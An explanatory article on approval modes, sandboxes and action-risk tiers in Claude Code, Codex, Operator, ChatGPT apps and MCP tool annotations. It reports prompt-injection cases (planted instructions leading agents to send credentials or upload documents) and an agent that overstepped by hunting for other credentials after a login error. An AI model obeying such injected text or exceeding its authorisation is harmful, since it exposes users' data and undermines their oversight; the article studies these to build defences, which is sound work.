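# Approval modes and action-risk tiers in coding and computer-use agents

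## What are approval modes, and why do agent products have them?

An approval mode is a setting in an AI agent product that determines which kinds of action the agent can take immediately and which need the user's permission first. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in software. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files and run commands, often on the user's own computer. Computer-use agents operate a browser or desktop by looking at screenshots, then clicking and typing. Both work with real files and accounts, so a mistake can destroy work or send a message that the user can't take back.

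Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post of April 2026, describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input. Because the user supplies a goal and leaves the steps to the model, the user cannot know in advance which commands the agent will try to run. The product therefore needs a way to decide whether to allow each command as it comes up.

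### From request to execution

Anthropic's developer documentation (as of November 2026) gives an example in which a programmer types "fix the failing tests in auth.ts" and the model finishes the task in four turns. In the first turn, the model requests `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads auth.ts and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they pass. The last turn contains only text, a short report to the programmer, and the loop ends.

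The model only produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, a structured request for one action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, in which the request names a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which displays a file) and the directory to run it in. The program around the model, called the harness, receives the request, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next step. UT Austin's August 2026 lecture *Coding agent fundamentals* stresses that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool.

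"Harness" is a new term with no settled definition. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) applies it to all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic's policy post uses it more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under. The harness matters for approval because it sits between a request and its effect, so it can run a tool call, block it or hold it.

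A permission prompt is a hold: the harness pauses and asks the user to allow or deny one tool call. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt that appears in Claude Code's Manual mode when the model wants to run `npm test`. It displays the command with a short description and offers four answers:

- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place;
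- no.

Reading files inside the project needs no permission in this mode, so in the auth.ts session the programmer would have to approve the first test run, the edit and the second test run. Choosing "don't ask again" at the first prompt would remove the third prompt. Codex, in its recommended preset for version-controlled folders as of June 2026, would normally complete the same session without asking for approval, provided the tests stayed inside the project and did not need the network.

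Several checks come before a prompt. Anthropic documents their order in Claude Code (November 2026):

1. Hooks, small programs that the user or an organisation supplies, inspect the call and may refuse it.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to the user.
4. The approval mode settles the calls it covers.
5. Allow rules, which are stored patterns, let matching calls run without a prompt.
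6. Whatever remains goes to the user.

Bypass mode, which removes permission prompts, takes effect only at the fourth step, so a deny rule still blocks a matching call in that mode. A refusal does not necessarily end the task, because the model usually receives it as the result of the tool call and then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### What an agent can do, and when it must ask

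Permission prompts control when an agent must ask before acting, but they don't limit what its commands can do once they run. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex documentation as of June 2026, describes separate settings for each. The sandbox mode sets technical limits, such as which folders Codex can change and whether its commands have network access. The operating system enforces these limits, so a command that tries to write outside the permitted folder fails. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting.

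The two settings combine in ways that don't fit on a single scale from "cautious" to "autonomous". With a read-only sandbox and an approval policy of "never", Codex cannot change anything and never asks for approval. More commonly, it edits files and runs commands freely inside the project folder (the workspace) but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. OpenAI also offers a flag, nicknamed `--yolo`, that turns off both the sandbox and approvals.

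Products have often blurred the distinction between when an agent must ask for approval and what it can reach. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* that early versions of Codex had one setting with three options (suggest, auto-edit and full-auto), which later versions split in two. With a single setting, a user who picks "full-auto" learns that the prompts will stop, but not what the agent can reach without them. A product that asks about every command may also look tightly controlled, but without a sandbox, one mistaken "yes" lets the command do anything the user's own account can do.

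### Prompts from the harness and confirmations from the model

Developers can also train or instruct the model to ask the user a question, called a confirmation, before a consequential step. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, relies largely on this design. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained it to seek approval before significant actions, such as submitting an order or sending an email, and to hand the browser to the user for passwords and payment details.

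Permission prompts from the harness and confirmation questions from the model may look much the same to the user, but they fail in different ways. The harness checks each call against its rules, whatever the model has concluded about it, while a confirmation question appears only if the model recognises that the step needs one. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

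Confirmations still handle some actions better than fixed rules do. When a harness receives a click at certain screen coordinates, the call alone doesn't show whether the button opens a menu or pays for a flight. The model has the page as input, so it may well be able to identify what the button does. If a browser agent relied on harness prompts instead of confirmations, it would either ask about every click or fail to ask about a consequential one.

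Codex combines the two mechanisms. Bolin explains that its harness adds a description of the sandbox to the model's prompt, along with instructions on when to ask for permission. If the model ignores those instructions and tries a forbidden command, the sandbox still blocks it. However, the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. In full-access mode, the local environment enforces no rules even on the shell, and compliance depends on the model's training to obey policy, according to a footnote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

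Claude Code's auto mode also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, but less reliably than a deny rule. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes to the shared repository, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block such actions. It rereads the conversation at each check rather than storing the limit as a rule. In a long session, Claude Code condenses older messages to save space, and the limit can be lost. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to write a deny rule (November 2026).

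### Why an agent might take a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching the machine's settings for other credentials.
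- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It might delete a resource that it takes for a test copy when colleagues are in fact sharing it.
- Prompt injection: text that an attacker has planted in a page, file or message makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. An agent searching an inbox might, for instance, obey an email that tells it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.
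- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

Which control can help depends on the cause. An agent that has mistaken a shared resource for a test copy is unlikely to request confirmation, even though the user would want it to. A harness prompt appears anyway, but the user then has to spot an error that the model missed. Overeager actions are also hard for a human reviewer to judge because they look like reasonable problem-solving, as the search for credentials did when it offered a plausible way past a login error.

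This list covers only cases where the user's request is sound. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds malicious or careless users as a separate source of risk, and gives an example from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether the action matched the user's wishes would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

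Such limits can also fail. In another case that Anthropic describes, a planted file led Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. Every restriction worked as designed, but the upload went through Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to permit for the product to function. A sandbox cannot distinguish a good use of a permitted connection from a bad one, which is a fair argument for keeping both kinds of control.

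### The cost of asking

Each prompt takes the user's time and attention, but removing one also removes a chance to stop an error. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The high acceptance rate suggests that useful refusals are rare and easy to miss, but it does not by itself prove inattention, because most requests in a coding session are harmless, such as running the tests, and should be approved.

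OpenAI has published figures that give a rough idea of how few approval prompts are worth refusing. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed within the sandbox and 720 that would have interrupted the user under manual approval. A reviewing model rejected seven of the 720. If its judgement was about right, a person would have answered roughly a hundred prompts for each one worth refusing, although the ratio depends heavily on the task and configuration.

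The same paper reports that users also get around approval prompts by switching to full access, writing rules broad enough to cover every command beginning with `python`, or approving commands they do not fully understand. A strict setting can therefore lead to less oversight than a milder one. A prompt's usefulness also depends on how well the user can judge the request. Anthropic expects the typical Claude Code user, a developer, to be able to read shell commands. It does not expect this of the office workers who use Cowork, so it confines the code Cowork runs to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system.

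Some approval prompts are safer to remove than others. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit, but it has no such copy of a remote database or a live deployment, as Anthropic points out (November 2026). A sandbox also limits the damage a bad action can do, and permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic added one to Claude Code.

In 2024 and early 2025, agents typically asked for approval one action at a time. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, let the model read files freely but required approval for writes, shell commands and network access. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. Over the following year, both companies used sandboxes more to reduce the number of approval requests, then began sending the remaining requests to a second model. Anthropic's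 *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview of such a mode on March 24, 2026, and OpenAI released its counterpart, Auto-review, in April. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on July 10. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14.

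## How do products sort actions by risk?

A product can require approval for every action, or for none, with little information about the actions. Any setting in between needs risk tiers, which are classes of action that the product treats alike, for example by running one class without approval and requiring approval for another. OpenAI and Anthropic explain their tiers mostly through examples. The examples differ because the products do different work, but the reasons behind them overlap considerably.

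### The criteria

The simplest criterion is whether an action changes anything. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (as of September 2026), only read actions run without a permission prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode. For shell commands, Anthropic maintains a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls`, which lists files, and `grep`, which searches them. A harness can apply this criterion without analyzing the task, but the criterion puts saving a draft in the same class as wiping a disk.

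Products sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much harm they could do. OpenAI used both criteria for its browser agent, Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. An action that is reversible in principle can still do lasting harm. The reminder's date takes seconds to correct, but the user may miss a dose before noticing the error.

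Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines harm and reversibility. A fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database, which holds a service's live data, scores 7. Leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

The scale also reflects where an action takes effect. Claude Code's auto mode trusts the folder the agent is working in and the remote repositories configured for it when the session started. It doesn't trust remotes the agent adds later, so the agent can't expand the trusted area itself (Anthropic, November 2026).

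Actions outside the project are more likely to affect other people. A force-push, which overwrites the history of a remote repository, can erase a colleague's work. Actions on the local machine can also affect others. By default, auto mode blocks wildcard deletions in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, because other programs may be using it. Its rules also depend on who created the item at risk. The agent may delete jobs it started earlier in the session, but it may delete a database it didn't create only if the user named that database.

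The remaining criterion is whether the user asked for the action. Anthropic graded the same sessions on a second 0–10 scale for how explicitly the user had requested what the agent did. Because this depends on the conversation as well as the action, the same command can be acceptable in one session and not in another. Auto mode interprets requests narrowly. In Anthropic's example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches. To clear a block on a force-push, the user has to name the branch, and "you can force-push" isn't enough. The approval then covers only that push unless the user has made it a standing permission.

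### Where the criteria conflict

Reading a file leaves the disk unchanged, but it may put a password into the agent's context, and a later action can then send it elsewhere. Claude Code's Manual mode therefore makes exceptions to its list of read-only commands that can run without approval. It runs `ps aux`, which lists running programs, without asking, but it asks before running `ps auxe`, which also prints the programs' environment variables, because these often contain access keys. On Windows, it also asks about commands that include a network path, because opening such a path can send the user's Windows credentials to the computer at the other end.

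When a tool runs on someone else's server, each request sends information to that server. Searching for a patient's name changes no data, but it reveals to the tool's operator whom the user is asking about. In *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked why ChatGPT requested confirmation for every call to an app whose tools were all read-only. Someone apparently from OpenAI replied that read-only tools aren't automatically exempt because they can still leak data to servers.

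Auto mode's rules for credentials depend on what the agent does with them. By default, the agent may read a project's `.env` file, where developers commonly store access keys, and send a key to the service it belongs to, but it may not print a live key into the transcript. Since version 2.1.257, the default rules have also blocked the agent from reading credentials that belong to the host machine rather than to the task.

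A small, reversible edit can also have large effects later. The file `.bashrc` contains commands that run when the user opens a new shell, so a changed line may run before anyone looks at it. Claude Code therefore treats `.bashrc` as a protected path, along with the `.git` folder and its own configuration, and doesn't let an ordinary allow rule approve changes there. Posting a comment can also have large effects, because some teams run software that carries out commands posted as comments. Auto mode therefore blocks a comment such as `atlantis apply`, which tells one such system to change live infrastructure.

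Products also differ in how much weight they give a user's request when the possible harm is severe. OpenAI designed Operator to refuse to trade stocks even when the user asked it to. In Anthropic's auto mode, a specific enough request overrides many of the blocks, but not those on sending code or secrets to an outside party. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Refusing protects users from serious mistakes, whether their own or the agent's, but it also stops users who know exactly what they want.

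### ChatGPT's app permissions

ChatGPT can connect to a user's accounts at other services, such as Google Drive or Outlook, through what OpenAI calls apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels of permission (as of September 2026):

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before reading information in the app or making changes.
- Allow read actions: ChatGPT reads without asking, but asks before making changes.
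- Allow low-risk actions: ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions without asking. Higher-risk actions may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- Allow all actions: ChatGPT carries out any supported action without asking. OpenAI warns that this option carries elevated risk.

"Allow low-risk actions" is the only level that requires a judgement about how risky a change is. According to OpenAI, an action may get a closer look if it reaches into another service, could reveal sensitive information or would be hard to reverse. Its examples are:

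- messages to other people, including emails, comments and invitations;
- changes to files or records, including new ones and deletions;
- changes to settings that control accounts, sharing, access or security;
- purchases and other financial transactions;
- disclosure of sensitive data, such as details of a person's identity, health or finances.

These examples cover most of what a user would want an app to do beyond reading. OpenAI gives no example of a low-risk change, so a user can't predict which edits would go through without confirmation. According to the forum reply, a model produces ChatGPT's confirmation dialogs based on the whole conversation, which may be why OpenAI doesn't publish a fixed list.

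OpenAI has used another set of names for app permissions: "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". These describe when ChatGPT stops to ask rather than what it may do. Under "Important actions", it asks before doing anything that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT.

More specific settings override general ones. A person with an eligible personal account can choose a default level for all apps and a different level for one connected account. Someone with two mailboxes could have ChatGPT ask about everything in one and read freely in the other. Choosing "Default" for a connection restores the level it inherits. "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless an account, workspace, app or connection policy overrides it. "Allow all actions" is not in the standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus, but it may be available for a single app or connection.

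In a workspace that an organisation manages, the permission level is one of several controls. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, role access determines who can use an app, action controls determine what the app can do, and permissions determine when ChatGPT asks for approval. Administrators can set a default permission for the workspace and a different one for any app that supports it.

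If an administrator enables only the read actions of a file-storage app but sets its permission to "Allow all actions", ChatGPT can read files without asking but can't edit them, because the permission level doesn't enable actions that the administrator has left off. The user's account at the storage service must also allow the action. Administrators can choose in advance whether to enable all new actions an app gains, only those that read, or none.

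Some workspaces keep a synced index, a searchable copy of content from a connected service. OpenAI notes that controls on an app's direct actions don't necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from that index. An administrator who wants to keep ChatGPT out of certain files may need to change the sync settings too.

When ChatGPT asks for approval, the prompt may let the user approve the action once, approve it along with future low-risk actions, or choose "Always allow". OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces, for connections that are available automatically, or for actions that require additional safety review. The user must also have explicitly connected a personal account. The saved approval doesn't override the app provider's permissions or OpenAI's safety protections.

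### Claude Code's three routes

Auto mode in Claude Code begins by deciding whether an action needs review at all. In Anthropic's original description of the mode, an action takes one of three routes:

1. Built-in safe tools and the user's own rules. Tools that can't modify anything, such as file reading and text search, run at once. So do calls that match an allow rule.
2. Edits inside the project. These run without review because the user can inspect them through version control, which keeps a history of the project's files.
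3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, tools from outside servers and changes to files elsewhere. A second model reviews these before they run.

Speed is part of the reason for this arrangement. Each review takes time, and Anthropic wanted routine edits to avoid the delay.

The two faster routes have exceptions. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one covering every command that begins with `python`, because the commands most capable of causing damage would otherwise skip the review. Edits to protected paths also go to the reviewing model, even inside the project. No allow rule can approve an `rm` command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical path, such as the user's home directory.

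By November 2026, Anthropic had rearranged these steps slightly. Claude Code first checked the user's allow, ask and deny rules, then let reads and project edits through, and sent most other actions to the reviewing model. Anthropic had also added a prompt that appeared the first time the agent's file tools tried to read something outside the project. The user could allow that read and choose whether later ones would run freely, trigger another prompt or fail.

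The third route covers actions ranging from running a test to deleting a server cluster, so Anthropic gives the reviewing model default rules. The original set had more than 20 block rules in four groups: destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting others. A few exceptions allowed harmless actions that would otherwise match a block rule, such as installing packages the project already declares.

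Anthropic has since loosened some of these rules and added many narrower ones. The original set blocked pushing directly to main, usually the branch that holds a project's shared, current version. By November 2026, the defaults allowed a push to any branch of the repository in use, including the default branch, except branches with names such as `production`. The reviewing model judged pushes to those branches individually, because they may publish the software.

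Some of the newer rules cover commands whose effects the reviewing model can't determine. For example, if the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the model can't see the variable's value, the model blocks the deletion even though it might be harmless. The agent can try again with the folder's actual path written out.

Auto mode usually blocks a risky action instead of asking the user about it. The agent carries on, and the user can see the blocked action in a list and approve a retry. This suits long tasks that nobody is watching, where a question might go unanswered for hours.

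### Operator's tasks and actions

As of January 2025, OpenAI's policy for Operator distinguished tasks (the goals users set) from actions (the steps the model takes to reach them). OpenAI sorted both by the harm they could do to the user or others and by how easy the outcome would be to reverse.

OpenAI's example is buying a pair of shoes, which involves searching for them, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. Buying the wrong pair could inconvenience and frustrate the user, so the company required safeguards for the last step. An agent that follows this policy can do most of the shopping by itself and ask just before it spends the money.

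The policy also required confirmation before actions such as sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In OpenAI's tests, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. On certain sites, including email services, Operator also paused if the user stopped watching, regardless of the next action.

OpenAI considered confirmation insufficient for some tasks, so it trained Operator to refuse stock trades, banking transactions and certain high-stakes decisions. Sorting whole tasks is useful here because the risk is clear only from the goal. Buying shares on a website involves much the same typing and clicking as buying shoes.

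OpenAI presented these refusals as a choice for an early stage of the product, and it has since offered some financial actions in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes actions that plugins provide to adults with US-registered accounts, and warns that ChatGPT is not a licensed investment adviser or broker-dealer. The two products aren't directly comparable, because a plugin gives ChatGPT a defined set of actions, whereas Operator clicked through websites built for people. Still, an action's tier can depend partly on how the product carries it out.

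### Eight actions under the three schemes

The table below applies the schemes to eight actions. The ChatGPT column is for a user who has chosen "Allow low-risk actions" and connected an app that can perform the action. "Open" marks cases that the company's published rules don't settle.

| Action | ChatGPT apps (September 2026) | Claude Code auto mode (November 2026) | Operator (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
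| Read a source file | Probably runs | Runs inside the project | Open |
| Read a credentials file | Open; may expose sensitive information | Runs for the project's `.env` file; blocks reading the host machine's credentials | Open |
| Edit a project file | May ask or refuse | Runs, except on protected paths, which go to review | Open |
| Install a package | Open | Runs if the project declares the package; otherwise open | Open |
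| Force-push | Open; may be difficult to undo | Blocks unless the user named the specific push | Open |
| Send an email | May ask or refuse | Open; blocks sensitive details that the user didn't authorise for the recipient | Asks |
| Buy shoes | May ask or refuse | Open | Asks |
| Change sharing settings | May ask or refuse | Blocks granting cloud or repository permissions; open for other sharing | Open |

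The other ChatGPT levels are easier to predict. "Always ask" would prompt for all eight actions, and "Allow read actions" would prompt for the six that make a change.

Many of the open cells reflect what each product is for. OpenAI built Operator for shopping, bookings and email, and its examples come from those tasks. But OpenAI also stated a general aim of confirming actions that "affect the state of the world", which seems to cover a change to sharing settings.

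The open cells for Claude Code matter more because users can connect it to email and other services through outside tools. A purchase made that way would normally go to the reviewing model. Anthropic's default lists have no rule specifically for purchases, so the verdict would depend on the model's more general instructions, including those on what the user has authorised.

Products treat file edits differently because the consequences differ. Claude Code edits a local copy, and colleagues usually don't see the change until someone pushes it. ChatGPT may be editing a shared document, where others can see the change immediately. Many online documents also keep a version history, so the reason to ask before editing is more that the change affects other people than that it might be hard to undo.

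### Tools that label themselves

A product can apply a tier only if it has information about what a tool does. Anthropic has this information for the tools it builds into Claude Code, but users also add tools from other developers. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a program called a server offers tools to an agent. The agent's product, called the client, connects to the server and calls its tools.

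Since March 2025, the standard has let servers attach labels called annotations to their tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the project behind the standard, explains the four that concern behaviour:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool doesn't modify its environment. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may delete or overwrite things rather than only add to them. The default is true.
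- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does. The default is true.

If a server omits a tool's labels, a client that follows the defaults will assume the tool can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. If a server it trusts provides labels, the client might run a read-only tool at once and show a warning before calling one named `delete_file`.

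The current revision of the standard, dated July 28, 2026, keeps this system. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a Python reference generated from the revision's schema, contains the same four hints and defaults. It also says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

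This warning exists because the labels can be false. A server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. While the annotations were being discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much to rely on it.

A client can more safely rely on a server's label when the label calls for more caution. If a server falsely labels a harmless tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it labels a destructive tool as harmless, the user may lose files. Claude Code supports one label that can only add caution. If a server marks a tool `requiresUserInteraction`, auto mode prompts the user directly, even when an allow rule matches the call (November 2026).

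Even honest servers often don't label their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from a random sample of 195 servers and found that 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none. The comparable figure for a curated selection of servers was 41.5%, so looking only at well-known servers overstates how common annotations are.

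*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers in the official MCP registry. Excluding one publisher whose template dominated the results, 47.2% of the tools had no annotations, and another 26.0% had a `destructiveHint` that meant nothing because the same tool was marked read-only.

The cautious defaults are awkward to apply when so many labels are missing. A client that follows them strictly will ask about every unlabelled search or lookup, adding to the approval fatigue that tiers should reduce, but one that ignores them may run an unlabelled deletion without asking. The MCP project reports that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. Most treat the user's decision to install a server as enough evidence of trust.

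Careful reviewers can also disagree about whether a tool is destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), an audit of how MCP tools handle approval, annotators labelled a sample of 60 tools and disagreed about whether five of them were destructive. All five performed actions that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. A server's developer has to record the same judgement as a single true-or-false value.

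Even an accurate label doesn't show the risk of combining a tool with others. The MCP project gives the example of `search_emails`, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send messages, an attacker could plant an instruction in a page that makes the agent find private emails and send them out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". A client that rates each tool separately might put all of them in a low tier and miss the danger.

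Several proposals would add labels for sensitive data or untrusted output, which could help a client recognise such combinations. In March 2026 the project counted five proposals for new annotations or related features, and its Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations later counted six. None is among the changes in the July revision.

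## How do coding agents decide when to stop and ask?

Coding agents use two main designs to decide when to pause for approval. Claude Code's modes set which kinds of action need a prompt, such as edits or shell commands. Codex puts a sandbox around the project and asks before the agent acts outside it. The choice of design matters most for commands such as `npm test`, because the user can't tell from the command what the tests will do.

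### Claude Code's six modes

As of November 2026, Anthropic documents six permission modes for Claude Code in a guide that covers versions up to 2.1.311. Users pick a mode when they start a session, or press Shift+Tab to change it while the agent works. Stored rules can allow or block particular commands within a mode.

In Manual mode, reads inside the project run freely and most other actions prompt, so Claude Code has to work out from the text of a command whether it only reads. Anthropic lists several cases in which the program asks about a command that might otherwise pass as a read:

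- Claude Code can't fully parse the command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters.
- The command moves to another directory and runs `git` there, because git can execute scripts stored in that directory.
- The command changes `PATH`, the variable that tells the shell where to look for programs.
- The command combines a wildcard with a program such as `find` or `sort`, because the wildcard could expand into an option that deletes or writes files.

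Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to a yes or a no. After a yes, it runs the action and then passes the comment to the model. After a no, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. In the main conversation, a no without a comment stops the agent until the user gives it something else to do.

Accept-edits mode (`acceptEdits`) removes the prompts for edits inside the working directory and for the file commands `mkdir`, `touch`, `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv`, `cp` and `sed`. Test runs, installs, pushes and writes to protected paths still prompt. Anthropic suggests this mode for people who prefer to review changes afterwards, for example with `git diff`, which shows changes to the files Git tracks. Reviewing afterwards works less well for deletions, because `rm` runs without a prompt and Git can't restore a file it never tracked.

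In plan mode (`plan`), the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user accepts the plan. When accepting it, the user also chooses whether to continue in auto mode or approve each edit manually. The chosen mode then applies to every action, including those the plan didn't mention.

During planning, the reviewing model approves or blocks shell commands by default if auto mode is available. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user before running any command outside its read-only list. Terminal sessions with bypass mode available are an exception. In those sessions, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing, but it doesn't block edits the model attempts.

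Don't-ask mode (`dontAsk`) refuses nearly every action that would otherwise trigger a permission prompt. Reads, read-only commands and actions the user approved in advance still run. Anthropic intends the mode for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer. A team could, for instance, approve `npm test` in advance and no other action that changes anything. The mode also blocks the tool that the model uses to ask the user questions.

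In auto mode (`auto`), Claude Code sends most commands to a reviewing model but still prompts the user when an ask rule matches. It also goes back to prompting after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

Bypass mode (`bypassPermissions`) runs almost everything without asking first, including writes to protected paths. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access. The user has to enable it when starting the session and accept a warning the first time. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code normally refuses to start in this mode under the root account, which has unlimited rights over the machine. A project's settings file can't select bypass mode, so a downloaded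 repository can't use that file to switch off the prompts. Once enabled, bypass mode comes just before auto mode in the Shift+Tab cycle, so users pass through it when cycling to auto mode.

A few actions trigger an approval prompt even in bypass mode. The most drastic is an `rm` command that would delete a critical path, such as the home directory. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, in a version from when auto mode was a research preview, calls this prompt a "circuit breaker against model error".

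Anthropic has since changed how the other modes handle these deletions. In September 2026, auto mode left the decision to Anthropic's reviewing model. By November, both auto and bypass modes showed a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and denied the command if nobody answered. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code immediately denies further such deletions. Version 2.1.311 added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that can turn off the prompt in bypass mode.

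The check looks only for `rm` and `rmdir` (a separate check covers PowerShell's equivalent), so a script that deletes the same folder by other means would get past it. Anthropic therefore warns users not to treat the check as a substitute for a sandbox.

### Codex's sandbox modes

The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name. In Manual mode, a user who approves the command also approves the script, usually without seeing it. A sandbox restricts what the script can do while it runs, whatever the command looks like.

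According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex runs the model's commands inside a sandbox, and any program that a command launches, such as a test runner or package manager, inherits the same limits. Codex asks for approval only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, which is called an escalation.

The user sets the boundary by choosing one of three sandbox modes:

- `read-only`: Codex can read files, but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network.
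- `workspace-write`: Codex can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace. Commands have no network access unless the user turns it on.
- `danger-full-access`: Codex runs commands with no sandbox limits on files or network.

As of June 2026, OpenAI counts the current directory and temporary directories such as `/tmp` as part of the workspace. The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside it stay read-only. This protects the project's saved history in `.git` from a mistaken command and prevents sandboxed commands from changing Codex's settings for the project in `.codex`.

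The agent can still damage the rest of the workspace without asking for approval. For example, it could delete uncommitted work, because the workspace files are inside the sandbox boundary. OpenAI advises users to commit their changes before handing over a task, which would let them recover the deleted work. The sandbox would also allow the wildcard deletions in `/tmp` that Claude Code's auto mode blocks, because a boundary based on location doesn't distinguish the agent's temporary files from another program's.

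Turning on network access removes the prompts for installs and pushes, but it gives every sandboxed command unrestricted outbound access. Users can restrict that access to listed domains by enabling a proxy. Web search has its own setting. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces its exposure to instructions planted in live pages. With full access, it searches the live web by default.

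Codex has separate approval rules for tools from connected apps because they don't run as shell commands. It may ask before calling a tool that declares side effects, and it always asks if the tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only.

### Codex's approval policies

The approval policy determines which requests reach the user:

- `untrusted`: Codex asks before running any command outside a set of known-safe reads.
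- `on-request`: Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.
- `never`: Codex shows no approval prompts and does what it can within the sandbox.
- `granular`: the user chooses which categories of request still prompt, and Codex rejects the others automatically.

Codex's granular policy has five categories: sandbox approvals, prompts from stored command rules, prompts from MCP tools, requests for extra permissions, and scripts that belong to skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of task). In OpenAI's sample configuration, the first three reach the user and Codex rejects the other two. A user can therefore reduce interruptions without allowing more actions, though the agent may fail to finish some tasks.

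In `workspace-write`, Codex edits project files without asking under both `untrusted` and `on-request`. Under `on-request`, it also runs the project's tests without asking, provided they stay inside the sandbox. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running them unless the test command is in the trusted set.

When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`, a combination OpenAI calls the Auto preset. Otherwise it recommends `read-only`, presumably because the user couldn't easily undo an edit. Depending on the setup, Codex may also start in `read-only` until the user marks the folder as trusted.

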